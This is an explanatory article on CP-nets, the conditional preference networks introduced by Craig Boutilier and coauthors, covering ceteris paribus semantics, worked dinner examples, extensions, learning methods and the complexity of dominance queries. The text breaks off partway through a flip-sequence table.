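# Craig Boutilier and CP-nets for representing conditional preferences

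## What a CP-net is and how to read one

A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, is a compact record of what a person prefers when one preference depends on another. A diner may want white wine if the soup is fish and red wine if it is vegetable. A CP-net records such statements in a diagram with small tables attached, and these imply that the diner prefers certain complete dinners to others. *Preference Logic* (2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions recommendation systems and product configuration among the uses.

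Craig Boutilier is a computer scientist who took his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 1992 and taught at the University of British Columbia until he returned to Toronto in 1999. He moved to Google in 2015 and is now Principal Scientist there, according to Google Research's page *Craig Boutilier*. He was first author on the conference paper that introduced CP-nets, *Reasoning with Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (1999), written with Ronen Brafman, Holger Hoos and David Poole. Carmel Domshlak joined the four for the full account, *CP-nets* (2004), in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, with Boutilier again as first author.

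### The trouble with ranking everything

A holiday flat might be described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a balcony, a lift or a dishwasher. Each feature is a *variable*, and a choice of one value for every variable is an *outcome*. Ten variables give 2^10 = 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs of outcomes, too many for anyone to rank one by one. Each comparison is also hard, as Boutilier and colleagues pointed out in 1999, because a person has to weigh two complete outcomes against each other.

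Assigning each of the 1,024 outcomes a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes, is no easier than ranking them. The usual shortcut is to score every feature separately and add up the scores, which takes only 20 numbers. But as Brafman and Domshlak explain in *Preference Handling*, a tutorial on the field, under an additive score anyone who prefers coffee with milk must also prefer tea with milk, since the score for milk cannot depend on the drink. Richer formulas allow for the dependence but still need numbers, and few people know exactly how much a feature such as vanilla is worth to them.

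A CP-net is built from the kind of statement people actually make, such as "in a minivan I prefer an automatic". The person ranks the values of one variable at a time, without assigning numbers, and the ranking may change with the values of other variables.

### All else being equal

Everyday statements of preference are vague about their scope. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson opened *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) by recalling that he had told his wife, when they were discussing what table to buy for the living room, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table is better than a square table of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table is better than any square one. This is a *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") preference, which compares only outcomes that differ only in the feature named.

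The remark about minivans could also mean that the speaker prefers every automatic minivan to every manual one, or a typical automatic to a typical manual. Brafman and Domshlak say the ceteris paribus reading is probably the most conservative natural one. It supports the fewest conclusions, so it is the least likely to attribute to people preferences they do not have.

In a CP-net, "all else" means every other variable on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not when the red is poisonous and the white is not. If poison is one of the variables, his statement applies to a choice between a safe red and a safe white, but not to a choice between a poisonous red and a safe white. If poison is not on the list, the network cannot represent that difference between the bottles. The choice of variables therefore matters a great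 deal, and it is made before anyone states a preference.

Suppose Hansson prefers round tables to square ones and oak to pine, all else being equal. Then a round oak table is best and a square pine table is worst. But because each preference applies only when all else is equal, the two together don't determine whether he would rather have a round pine table or a square oak one.

### Preferential independence

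The formal idea behind ceteris paribus statements comes from decision theory. Write $o \succeq o'$ when a person likes outcome $o$ at least as much as $o'$, and $o \succ o'$ when the person likes it strictly more. Divide the variables into two groups, $X$ and $Y$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be any two ways of filling in the variables in $X$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ any two ways of filling in those in $Y$. Then $X$ is *preferentially independent* of $Y$ if, in every case,

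$$x_1y_1 \succeq x_2y_1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x_1y_2 \succeq x_2y_2.$$

This means the ranking of $X$ does not depend on the value of $Y$, as long as $Y$ has the same value on both sides of the comparison. For example, someone who prefers blue cars to red ones, whatever the make, has a colour preference that is independent of make.

Preferential independence, unlike independence in probability theory, can hold in one direction only. Brafman and Domshlak describe a buyer who ranks four cars, from best to worst, as cheap Toyota, cheap BMW, expensive BMW, expensive Toyota. The buyer prefers the cheaper car of either make, so price is independent of make. But make is not independent of price, because the buyer prefers the Toyota among cheap cars and the BMW among expensive ones.

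Most preferences worth recording are independent of some things only after other things are settled. For this, divide the variables into three groups, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, and fix $Z$ at some value $z$. $X$ is *conditionally preferentially independent* of $Y$ given $z$ if, for all $x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2$,

$$x_1y_1z \succeq x_2y_1z \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x_1y_2z \succeq x_2y_2z.$$

If this holds for every value $z$, then $X$ is conditionally preferentially independent of $Y$ given $Z$. The ranking of $X$ may change when $Z$ changes, but once $Z$ is fixed it does not change with $Y$. For a diner who chooses wine to suit the soup, whatever the main course, wine is conditionally preferentially independent of the main course given the soup.

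### The graph, the tables and what they mean

A CP-net over a set of variables is a directed graph with one node for each variable and a *preference table* attached to each node. An arrow from one variable (the *parent*) to another (the *child*) means that the parent's value can change the person's preference over the child's values. The table for a variable has one row for each combination of its parents' values, and each row ranks the variable's own values from best to worst, without ties in the basic version. By drawing the arrows, the person also claims that each variable is conditionally preferentially independent of all the others given its parents.

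The 2004 paper illustrates this with a dinner. The diner prefers meat to fish as the main course. The diner doesn't want two fish courses, so the preferred soup depends on the main course. The preferred wine depends on the soup. The graph is a chain, with an arrow from main course to soup and another from soup to wine.

| Variable | When the parent is | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | (no parent) | meat ≻ fish |
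| Soup | meat | fish soup ≻ vegetable soup |
| Soup | fish | vegetable soup ≻ fish soup |
| Wine | fish soup | white ≻ red |
| Wine | vegetable soup | red ≻ white |

Five rows replace a ranking of eight dinners, which is a small saving. But with ten yes-or-no variables, each with at most two parents, at most 40 rows replace a ranking of 1,024 outcomes.

A ranking of all the outcomes *satisfies* a CP-net if it agrees with every row of every table, all else being equal. More exactly, if the row for parent values $u$ puts $x$ above $x'$, the ranking must have $yxu \succ yx'u$ for every way $y$ of filling in the remaining variables. For example, to agree with the row "white over red with fish soup", a ranking of dinners must put white above red with fish soup both when the main course is meat and when it is fish.

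If the graph is *acyclic*, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, at least one ranking satisfies the CP-net. Boutilier and colleagues proved this in 2004 by constructing such a ranking. They start with a variable that has no parents and rank every outcome with its best value above every outcome with its next-best value, and so on down. They then do the same within each block, using the remaining variables.

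That ranking is usually one of several, and a conclusion that holds in one may fail in another. A CP-net $N$ therefore *entails* that $o$ is better than $o'$, written $N \models o \succ o'$, if $o$ is above $o'$ in every ranking that satisfies $N$. When $N$ entails neither order, the two outcomes are *incomparable*. This means only that the tables do not contain enough information to order them, not that the person is indifferent and likes them equally.

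### The eight dinners in order

Each row of a table compares dinners that differ in a single variable. Entailment is transitive, so the reader can link these comparisons into longer ones. If a CP-net entails that one dinner beats a second and that the second beats a third, it also entails that the first beats the third. Starting from the best dinner and making it worse one change at a time gives a chain of seven.

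| Place in the chain | Main course | Soup | Wine | Why it beats the next dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meat | fish | white | white beats red with fish soup |
| 2 | meat | fish | red | fish soup beats vegetable soup with meat |
| 3 | meat | vegetable | red | red beats white with vegetable soup |
| 4 | meat | vegetable | white | meat beats fish |
| 5 | fish | vegetable | white | vegetable soup beats fish soup with fish |
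| 6 | fish | fish | white | white beats red with fish soup |
| 7 | fish | fish | red | (nothing below it) |

The missing dinner has fish, vegetable soup and red wine. It is worse than dinner 3, which differs from it only in having meat, and better than dinner 5, which differs from it only in having white wine where the diner wants red. By transitivity, it is also worse than dinners 1 and 2 and better than dinners 6 and 7. Only the comparison with dinner 4 remains.

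So the open question is between (meat, vegetable soup, white) and (fish, vegetable soup, red). The two differ in both main course and wine, so no row compares them directly. Nor can a chain of steps connect them, because no other dinner has to come between them: everything else is either above both or below both. They can change places without disturbing any other comparison, and both of the resulting rankings satisfy the tables:

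- **Meat dinner fourth:** the four meat dinners take the top four places, and (fish, vegetable soup, red) comes fifth. This is the ranking that the block-by-block construction produces.
- **Fish dinner fourth:** (fish, vegetable soup, red) moves up to fourth place and (meat, vegetable soup, white) drops to fifth.

A ranking that ties the two would also fit. The eight dinners make 28 pairs, and the CP-net entails an order for all but this one, which is incomparable.

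The meat dinner has the preferred main course, but the wrong soup for meat and the wrong wine for that soup. The fish dinner has the wrong main course, but the soup the diner prefers with fish and the wine the diner prefers with that soup. Violating a parent's preference is worse than violating its child's, but as Boutilier and colleagues noted of the same three-variable chain in 1999, the meaning of a CP-net does not settle whether one violation at the top is worse than two further down. A real diner could prefer either dinner, so a program that has to rank them must get the answer from the diner or assume something the diner never stated.

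With three variables a reader can find the chains by eye, though in large networks the search for one can be expensive.

### The resemblance to Bayesian networks

A CP-net is laid out like a Bayesian network, the standard diagram for reasoning about probabilities. *BayesL* (2025), a paper on checking the properties of Bayesian networks, uses the example of a student whose grade depends on the difficulty of the course and the student's intelligence. As in a CP-net, the graph is directed and acyclic, and each variable has a table with entries for every combination of its parents' values. Both kinds of table are called CPTs, short for conditional probability table in a Bayesian network and conditional preference table in a CP-net.

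The tables in a Bayesian network hold probabilities and together define a single joint probability function, which gives every complete state of affairs a probability. Each row in a CP-net's tables holds only a preference order, and the tables together define a set of rankings. The dinner example shows that this set can have more than one member even when the network is tiny and every row is filled in. Boutilier and colleagues called the similarity between the two kinds of network a surface one and the relation between nodes in a CP-net "generally quite weak" by comparison.

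An arrow in a CP-net means that a person's preference about one thing depends on another, not that one causes the other. Fish soup changes which wine the diner would prefer, but it doesn't cause white wine to be served. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) proposes a theory in which causal graphs constrain what a person should value, and contrasts it with CP-nets and their relatives, whose arrows encode whatever dependencies a person's preferences have.

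### One choice, no risk

Boutilier and his coauthors designed CP-nets for single-stage decisions with complete information, in which a person chooses once and each available action leads to a known outcome. They set aside preferences over sequences of outcomes, uncertainty about how the world works, and the person's attitude to risk.

The exclusion of risk matters because ordinary purchases often involve it. Suppose a restaurant offers a choice between meat with vegetable soup and red wine for certain, and a coin toss between the best and worst of the eight dinners. The CP-net entails a complete order of these three dinners, but it doesn't determine which option to choose, because that depends on how much better the best dinner is than the others. Two diners with identical rankings could reasonably choose differently. Brafman and Domshlak observe that a traveller who cares about when a plane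 actually lands is likewise choosing among probability distributions over arrival times. In the classical approach to such choices, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern give each outcome a utility and rank gambles by their expected utility. This ranking depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, and a CP-net contains no numbers.

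## Writing down a person's preferences as a CP-net

A person or a program can gather the information for a CP-net through an interview. An example about evening dress from Boutilier and colleagues shows the steps well because one of its variables has two parents.

1. Choose the variables and list the possible values of each. Here they are the jacket (black or white), the trousers (black or white) and the shirt (red or white).
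2. For each variable, ask which of the others could change the person's preference over its values. The wearer prefers a black jacket and black trousers whatever else he has on, so neither variable has a parent. His preferred shirt depends on both.
3. For every combination of the parents' values, ask for a ranking of the variable's own values, all else being equal. The jacket and the trousers need one row each. The shirt needs four: red over white in the two rows where jacket and trousers match, because a white shirt would look colourless, and white over red in the two rows where they differ, because a red one would look flashy.
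4. Check the result. Look for chains of arrows that lead back to where they started, and read some of the less obvious conclusions back to the person.

If the wearer forgets at the second step that his preference between shirts depends on the colour of the trousers as well as the jacket, he has to give one ranking of shirts for a black jacket, and that ranking will be wrong for one of the two colours of trousers.

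Causal knowledge can help in choosing a variable's parents, but the preference graph should not simply copy a causal diagram. In Vassend's theory, once we know a variable's direct effects, nothing else should change how we value it, except possibly its own causes. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction. Once we assume that the reaction will, or will not, occur, a factor that raises its risk no longer affects the value of giving the drug. In a preference graph that follows this rule, the adverse reaction can be a parent of the drug, so the arrow runs from effect to cause.

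### How large the tables get

Twenty yes-or-no variables give 2^20 = 1,048,576 outcomes. If each variable has at most two parents, each table has at most four rows, so the whole network has at most 80. (An acyclic network has at most 75, because at least one variable has no parents and another has at most one.)

The saving depends on each variable having few parents. A variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows, and one that depends on all nineteen others needs 524,288. A parent with many values also makes the table large. In *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, Yaman and desJardins (2012) describe an online trader who prefers payment by cheque for items up to $50 and by credit card above that. If price can take 1,000 values, the payment table has 1,000 rows, nearly all of them repeats. Yaman and desJardins group the rows into two price ranges but keep all 1,000 prices as values, so the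 network can still represent a preference for $20 over $30.

### A priority the person may not have meant

Take just the soup and the wine from the dinner example, and suppose the diner now prefers fish soup outright. That row and the two rows for wine are enough to order all four combinations:

fish soup, white ≻ fish soup, red ≻ vegetable soup, red ≻ vegetable soup, white

So the diner prefers fish soup with the wrong wine to vegetable soup with the right one. The diner may never have considered that comparison, but it follows from soup having no parents, which means that the diner prefers fish soup whatever the wine, even if the only bottle is red. Boutilier and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. An arrow from soup to wine gives the soup preference priority, as well as showing that the wine preference depends on the soup.

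To test whether a diner's preference over soups depends on the wine, an interviewer can ask whether the diner would still want fish soup if only red wine were left. If the answer is no, the preference does depend on the wine, so wine must be a parent of soup. But soup is already a parent of wine, so the network now has a cycle.

### Cycles that contradict themselves

Suppose someone is choosing a sofa and cushions, each either blue or grey. Given the sofa, this person wants cushions in the other colour, but given the cushions, they want a sofa in the same colour. Each variable is then a parent of the other.

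Suppose a room has a blue sofa and blue cushions. Changing the cushions to grey is an *improving flip*, which means changing one variable to a value that its table ranks higher while everything else stays fixed. Once the cushions are grey, changing the sofa to grey is also an improving flip. The tables then favor changing the cushions back to blue, and after that, changing the sofa back to blue. These four flips lead back to the original room, so no ranking can satisfy the tables, because it would have to rank that room above itself.

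Some cyclic networks are consistent. If the person wants the cushions to match the sofa and the sofa to match the cushions, any ranking that puts the two matching rooms above the two mismatched ones satisfies both tables. The tables don't determine which matching room is better. Whether a cyclic network is consistent therefore depends on the rows of its tables as well as its arrows.

An acyclic network needs no such check, because the block-by-block construction always produces a ranking that satisfies it. Some variable $X$ has no parents, since otherwise one could follow arrows backwards forever, which in a finite graph requires a cycle. The blocks are ordered from the best value of $X$ to the worst, so they satisfy the table for $X$. This order cannot conflict with any other table, because each row of those tables compares outcomes with the same value of $X$, which lie in the same block.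 Within a block, only the other variables remain, and their network is still acyclic, so the same argument applies until no variables are left.

### Indifference

Adding ties to the tables is riskier than it looks. Consider a diner who says: "I don't mind whether I have fish or meat, but I want white wine with fish and red with meat." This sounds perfectly sensible. Under the ceteris paribus reading it is a contradiction:

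fish, white ≻ fish, red ∼ meat, red ≻ meat, white ∼ fish, white

The first and third steps come from the wine table. The second and fourth come from the diner's indifference between fish and meat, which has to hold whichever wine is served. But someone who wants white wine with fish and red with meat is presumably not indifferent between fish and meat when the only wine is white. The diner probably means that fish with white is as good as meat with red.

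According to Boutilier and colleagues, indifference between two values of a variable is safe if the rows of its children's tables are the same for both values. The diner could say "I don't mind fish or meat" if the preferred wine were the same with either.

### The case for acyclic networks

Boutilier and his coauthors restrict most of their work to acyclic networks, and they anticipate the complaint that real preferences are often cyclic. Part of their answer is that acyclic networks had worked well in two projects, one on laying out web pages and one on presenting medical records. In other domains, they found it hard to come up with cyclic networks that made intuitive sense. They attribute this to all the variables in a cycle being equally important, which is seldom true of real preferences. Their evidence comes from experience with a few applications rather than a survey of what people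 prefer. Web page layout could also involve cyclic preferences, since the best way to show one part of a page may depend on how its neighbours are shown, and vice versa.

Merging the variables in a cycle removes it. Sofa and cushions become a single variable with four values, and the person ranks the four combinations directly. Merging also works for the indifferent diner, who can rank fish with white wine and meat with red wine equally. But it makes the CP-net less compact. Two variables with ten values each become one variable with a hundred, and the table for any child of the merged variable needs a row for each of those hundred values.

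### Adding importance

Merging does not help with the two dinners that the full dinner network leaves incomparable: meat, vegetable soup and white wine against fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The tables are consistent, but they don't settle this trade-off. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, argue that such trade-offs come up all the time, because the best outcome is often unavailable. In their version of the evening-dress example, the only clean clothes are a black velvet jacket with white velvet trousers and a white silk jacket with black silk trousers, and the wearer's wife forbids mixing velvet and silk. He prefers black for both garments, so he has to know whether the color of the jacket or of the trousers matters more.

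Their extension, the TCP-net (for "trade-offs-enhanced"), adds statements of the form "$X$ is more important than $Y$", which apply when the preference over each variable does not depend on the other. Under such a statement, an outcome with a better value of $X$ is preferred to one with a worse value, whatever the values of $Y$, if all other variables stay the same. Importance can also be conditional. A traveller may care more about the length of a journey than about the airline when giving a talk the next day, and more about the airline otherwise.

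The statement "the main course is more important than the wine" settles the pair of dinners in favour of meat. The opposite statement, that the wine is more important whatever the soup, contradicts the original tables. It would rank fish, fish soup and white wine above meat, fish soup and red wine, but the tables entail the reverse. A diner who prefers the fish dinner has to limit the statement to vegetable soup. The limited statement is consistent with the dinner tables, since one of the two rankings that satisfy them puts the fish dinner ahead. However, Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony guarantee consistency only for networks whose graph of preference and importance arrows has no cycle for any combination of values of the conditioning variables. They also draw arrows from each conditioning variable to the two variables whose relative importance it decides. Here the soup is the conditioning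 variable, and its arrow to the main course forms a cycle with the arrow from main course to soup.

The statements in a CP-net also can't express a trade-off that holds only up to a limit. For example, a traveller may accept a worse airline to get a better departure time, but only if the airline is still among her top three. Representing this requires either merging airline and departure time into one variable or using numbers.

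### Adding numbers

In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001) replace each row's ranking with scores. The utility of an outcome is the sum of one score per variable, and each score depends only on the variable's own value and those of its parents. For the dinner, with $M$ for main course, $S$ for soup and $W$ for wine:

$$u(M,S,W) = f_M(M) + f_S(S,M) + f_W(W,S)$$

Suppose the soup preferred with the chosen main course scores 2, the wine preferred with the chosen soup scores 1, and the other soup, the other wine and a fish main course each score 0. We then only have to choose the score for a meat main course.

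| Main course | Soup | Wine | Total if meat scores 5 | Total if meat scores 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meat | fish | white | 8 | 5.5 |
| meat | fish | red | 7 | 4.5 |
| meat | vegetable | red | 6 | 3.5 |
| meat | vegetable | white | 5 | 2.5 |
| fish | vegetable | red | 3 | 3 |
| fish | vegetable | white | 2 | 2 |
| fish | fish | white | 1 | 1 |
| fish | fish | red | 0 | 0 |

The meat dinner wins the disputed comparison by 5 to 3 if meat scores 5, but the fish dinner wins by 3 to 2.5 if meat scores 2.5. Both columns are consistent with every row of the original CP-net.

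The scores must let each variable *dominate its children*. This means that when a variable changes to a worse value, its own score must fall by at least as much as its children's scores rise in total. Suppose the diner has vegetable soup and switches from meat to fish. Vegetable soup is preferred with fish but not with meat, so the soup's score rises by 2. Meat must therefore score at least 2 more than fish, as it does at both 5 and 2.5. Soup also dominates wine, because changing the soup can raise the wine's score by at most 1 and the preferred soup is worth 2. If meat scored only 1.5, then fish with vegetable soup and white wine would total 2 and beat the same dinner with meat, contrary to the first row of the CP-net. If meat scored exactly 2, those dinners would tie, which the 2001 condition permits but a strict preference for meat does not.

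Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. They also give a quicker test, which is stricter than necessary. For each variable, the smallest difference between any two of its scores must be at least as large as its children's largest score differences added together. The dinner example also passes this test.

The diner can also use the numbers to choose between gambles, provided they are true utilities and not just rankings. With meat at 5, a guaranteed dinner of meat, vegetable soup and red wine is worth 6, while a coin toss between the best and worst dinners averages 4. But the diner now has to supply much more information than a preference ordering. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman expected people to find the arrows and the scores within a row fairly easy to provide, and treated the weights that make different rows comparable as the harder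 part. They had not yet tested this on users.

Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan (2012) proved in *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* that every acyclic CP-net has at least one scoring of this form, and that a program can find one by solving a set of linear inequalities. But a program that picks 5 for meat and one that picks 2.5 recommend different dinners to the same person, so choosing the numbers well still requires more information from that person.

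### Learning a CP-net from answers and choices

Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan built a flight-booking prototype that collects this further information from choices. The program scores the available flights and shows the top ten, and the user picks the best. Each choice adds nine inequalities, one for each flight passed over, which the program uses to compute new scores. In tests with real New York–Boston flights, it put the best flight first immediately in 73% of cases and within three rounds in 89%. Scoring each feature separately, with no conditional preferences, took many more rounds. However, the users were simulated, and their preferences came from the same family of models that the program was fitting, so the tests are good evidence for the algorithm but little evidence about real travellers.

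Other programs try to learn the arrows and tables themselves. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, studied learners that ask which of two outcomes a person prefers, where the two differ in a single variable. To find out how many questions such a learner needs, they calculated the *VC dimension* of CP-nets, which is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every pattern of answers fits some network. With $n$ yes-or-no variables and at most $k$ parents each, it is at least

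$$(n-k)2^k + 2^k - 1.$$

For 20 variables with at most two parents each, the VC dimension is 75, the same as the largest possible number of rows. With no limit on parents, it is 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575. By a classical result, the number of questions a learner needs in the worst case is at least about 0.415 times the VC dimension, which is 32 questions with the two-parent limit and more than 435,000 without it. An interview is therefore only feasible if the person's preferences have few dependencies, and the learner has to assume this in advance.

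Comparing outcomes that differ in one variable keeps the problem manageable, because each answer bears on one row of one table. Outcomes that differ in more variables are harder to use, since their order may depend on a long chain of rows. Even checking whether a given network agrees with a set of such comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Alanazi and colleagues report that this holds for acyclic networks with at most two parents per variable and for outcomes that differ in at most two variables.

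People also make mistakes and contradict themselves. Alanazi and colleagues adapted their method for networks with at most one parent per variable so that it tolerates some wrong or missing answers. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* presents another algorithm for this problem and tests it on synthetic and real data.

Shops keep records of sales but rarely of comparisons. Gimenez and Mengin (2024), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, learned CP-nets from three lists of cars that Renault had sold, each with 14,786 to 27,088 cars and 44 to 87 features per car. Their program looks for the network that gives the shortest description of the sales. It describes each car by recording only the features that the network's recommendations would otherwise get wrong, so a network that ranks common cars highly gives short descriptions.

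Gimenez and Mengin trained their program on 80% of each list and tested it on the rest. In the test, they revealed each car's features one at a time, in random order, and had the program guess the next. After they sorted the cars into three clusters and learned a network for each, the guesses were right 88.4%, 88.9% and 92.8% of the time on the three lists. Bayesian networks were more accurate on two of the lists but much slower, and on the third, which had 87 features, they did not finish within 72 hours. Gimenez and Mengin suspect that their networks were less accurate because they had to be acyclic, which would count against the earlier defence of that restriction.

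These networks describe groups of buyers. The data contain nothing about who bought each car, and a sale may reflect a special offer or a shortage as much as a preference. Guessing the next feature tests only the top entry in each row, so a network could score well even if the rest of its rankings were wrong.

### Do people's preferences fit?

Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, observe that researchers usually choose a model of preferences on the assumption that it can describe people accurately. Any strict ranking of outcomes satisfies some CP-net if the network may have cycles and each variable may have any number of parents. So experiments have to establish whether people's preferences fit acyclic networks with few parents, and whether people mean their statements ceteris paribus.

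da Silva Neves and Kaci (2009), in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, tested the ceteris paribus reading. Thirty first-year psychology students in Toulouse ranked eight menus, made up of fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake. They also compared all 28 pairs of menus and the three pairs of single items. From each student's comparisons the researchers extracted general statements, such as "fish over meat" or "with red wine, meat over fish". They then generated a ranking of the menus from these statements under four readings and compared it with the student's own. For "I prefer fish to meat", the readings are:

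- ceteris paribus: a fish menu beats a meat menu if the two are otherwise the same;
- strong: every fish menu beats every meat menu;
- optimistic: at least one fish menu beats all the meat menus;
- pessimistic: at least one meat menu is worse than all the fish menus.

The optimistic and pessimistic readings fitted the students' rankings better than the other two. This counts against the ceteris paribus reading, but not decisively. Ceteris paribus statements leave many pairs of menus unordered, and the researchers needed a complete ranking, so they added a rule that places every menu as high, or as low, as the statements allow. That rule isn't part of a CP-net, and it may explain some of the poor fit. The researchers also discarded answers of "equally preferred" and "incomparable", and incomparable pairs are where a CP-net differs most from a complete ranking.

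## Finding the best outcome and comparing alternatives

Once a diner has filled in the tables, a program can use them to choose the best dinner, put a list of dinners in order, or check whether the CP-net entails that one dinner is better than another. Choosing the best dinner is easy, but comparing two dinners can be very hard. The reverse tends to be true of numerical models. Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2003) point out in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* that with soft constraints, which attach scores to combinations of values, it is easy to compare two outcomes but hard to find the best one.

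### The forward sweep

To find the best dinner, a program goes through the variables, parents before children, and gives each one its best value given its parents' values. Here it picks meat, then fish soup (preferred with meat), then white wine (preferred with fish soup). Boutilier and colleagues call this procedure a forward sweep. It also works when some values are fixed in advance. If the kitchen has only fish as a main course, the program keeps fish and picks vegetable soup and red wine.

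No other fish dinner can be better. If the sweep starts from fish, fish soup and white wine, for example, changing the soup to vegetable is an improving flip, and so is then changing the wine to red. Each step of a sweep either improves the dinner or leaves it unchanged, and the sweep ends at the same dinner wherever it starts, so that dinner beats all the others with the same fixed values.

The program looks up one row per variable, so its running time is proportional to the number of variables, or O(*n*) for *n* variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, it finds the best of 1,048,576 outcomes in 20 look-ups.

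The medical-records project used the sweep to rearrange a screen. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a physician states preferences about how to show six items in a patient's file. By default, the program hides the CT scan and the latest notes and shows a processed version of the X-ray. When a reader zooms in on one corner of the CT scan, the program fixes that choice and sweeps again. It then shows the unprocessed X-ray with a summary of the notes beside it.

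### When only some outcomes are available

The sweep requires a free choice of every value that is not fixed. Suppose instead that the kitchen can serve only two dinners: meat with vegetable soup and white wine, or fish with vegetable soup and red wine. These two dinners are the only pair that is incomparable under the dinner network, so neither can be called best.

A program could still sweep, choosing at each step the best value that some available dinner allows. It would pick meat first and so return the meat dinner. No available outcome beats one chosen this way, because it comes first among the available outcomes in one of the rankings that satisfy the CP-net. But it may not beat all the others, as this pair shows. To find all the unbeaten outcomes, a program has to compare the available ones with one another, which can require the hardest kind of query.

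### Ranking a list

A shop listing products for a customer must avoid placing a product above one that the CP-net entails is better, but it does not have to prove that each product is better than the next. It therefore needs only an *ordering query*, which tests whether placing one outcome above another is consistent with the CP-net.

Boutilier and colleagues give a quick test for comparing two outcomes in an acyclic network. It uses a variable on which the outcomes differ but whose ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on) have the same values in both. If the first outcome has the better value for that variable, at least one ranking that satisfies the CP-net puts the first outcome above the second. The block-by-block construction produces such a ranking if it handles the ancestors first and this variable next.

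Two different outcomes always have a variable of this kind, since the first variable on which they differ, going from parents to children, qualifies. The test therefore shows in O(*n*) time that at least one of the two orders is consistent, but it may miss that the other is consistent too. For the two incomparable dinners, only the main course qualifies. The wines also differ, but wine has the main course as an ancestor. The test shows that the meat dinner can be put first but misses that the fish dinner can be too.

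To sort *m* outcomes, a program can run the test on every pair, which takes O(*nm*²) time. For 100 products with 20 variables, there are 4,950 pairs and at most 99,000 variable checks. The results never form a cycle, because whenever the test allows only one order, the higher outcome has the better value on the first variable where the two differ. All these placements therefore agree with a single block-by-block ranking. A program can instead sort by that ranking directly, which takes about 660 comparisons for 100 products.

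Such a list contains many placements that the customer never endorsed. Suppose the holiday flat has ten yes-or-no features and no preference depends on another. The CP-net then entails that one flat is better than another only if it is at least as good on every feature. It therefore orders only 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs of flats, or 11%. The sorting program decides the order of the other 89%, and the list doesn't show which placements came from the customer.

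### Chains of improving flips

A *dominance query* asks whether the CP-net entails that one given outcome is better than another. A chain of improving flips from the supposedly worse outcome to the better one proves that it does.

This method is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false, because each flip applies one row of a table and entailment is transitive. For acyclic networks it is also complete, meaning that a chain exists whenever the CP-net entails the preference. The improving flips between the eight dinners can be drawn as arrows from worse to better. These arrows never form a loop, because some ranking satisfies all the tables. If no path leads from dinner A to dinner B, some ranking of all eight respects every arrow and still puts A above B. That ranking satisfies every table, so the CP-net does not entail that B is better.

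Finding the chain can take some care. Suppose the query is whether meat, vegetable soup and red wine beats fish, fish soup and red wine. Two flips prove that it does:

(fish, fish soup, red) → (fish, vegetable soup, red) → (meat, vegetable soup, red)

A program that changed the main course first would reach meat, fish soup and red wine. Fish soup is the preferred soup with meat, so the soup can no longer change to vegetable. The main course cannot change back to fish either. The only flip left is from red wine to white, which gives the best dinner, so the search ends without reaching its target.

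### The TreeDT algorithm

Boutilier and colleagues avoid such dead ends with an algorithm called TreeDT, for networks in which all variables have two values and the graph is a tree, so that no variable has more than one parent. It works from the bottom of the network upwards:

1. Remove any variable that has no remaining children and already has its target value. Repeat this as often as possible. If no variables are left, answer yes.
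2. Find a variable that has an improving flip although none of its remaining descendants has one. If there is none, answer no.
3. Make that flip and return to step 1.

In the query above, the wine is already red, as the target requires, so the program removes it. The soup is now at the bottom. It is fish, but the target requires vegetable. Changing it is an improving flip when the main course is fish, so the program makes the change and removes the soup. Finally, it changes the main course from fish to meat, removes it and returns yes.

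Removing the wine is safe because no other preference depends on it. Working upwards is safe because, in a tree, a variable separates its descendants from everything else. If none of a variable's descendants can improve but some still have to change, the variable itself must flip first. The program therefore never has to undo a choice.

The program can also show that two dinners are incomparable, by answering no when run in each direction. Starting from meat, vegetable soup and white wine, with the fish dinner as the target, it changes the wine to red, removes the wine and soup variables, and stops because meat cannot improve to fish. In the other direction, it changes fish to meat, vegetable soup to fish soup and red wine to white, then stops because the target has vegetable soup, which is the worse soup with meat.

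### How the shape of the network changes the cost

For acyclic networks with two-valued variables, the 2004 results were as follows.

| Shape of the graph | Cost of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| Tree | O(*n*²) |
| Polytree (at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows), with a limit on the number of parents | polynomial |
| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
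| More directed paths, but a polynomial number | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | at least as hard, exact complexity unknown |

Trees take quadratic time because of the length of the chains. A variable may have to flip back and forth so that its children can change, and then once more to reach its own target value. In a tree, each variable flips at most *n* times. Boutilier and colleagues show that long chains occur even when the network is a single line.

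In this example, five variables, X1 to X5, each have value 0 or 1, and each is the parent of the next. X1 is better at 1. X2 and X3 are better when they match their parent, and X4 and X5 are better when they differ from theirs. The starting outcome is 01010 and the target outcome is 11111.

| Flip | Variable changed | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X3 | 01110 |
| 2 | X4 | 01100 |
| 3 | X5 | 01101 |
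| 4 | X2 | 00101 |
| 5 | X3 | 00001 |
| 6 | X4 | 00011 |
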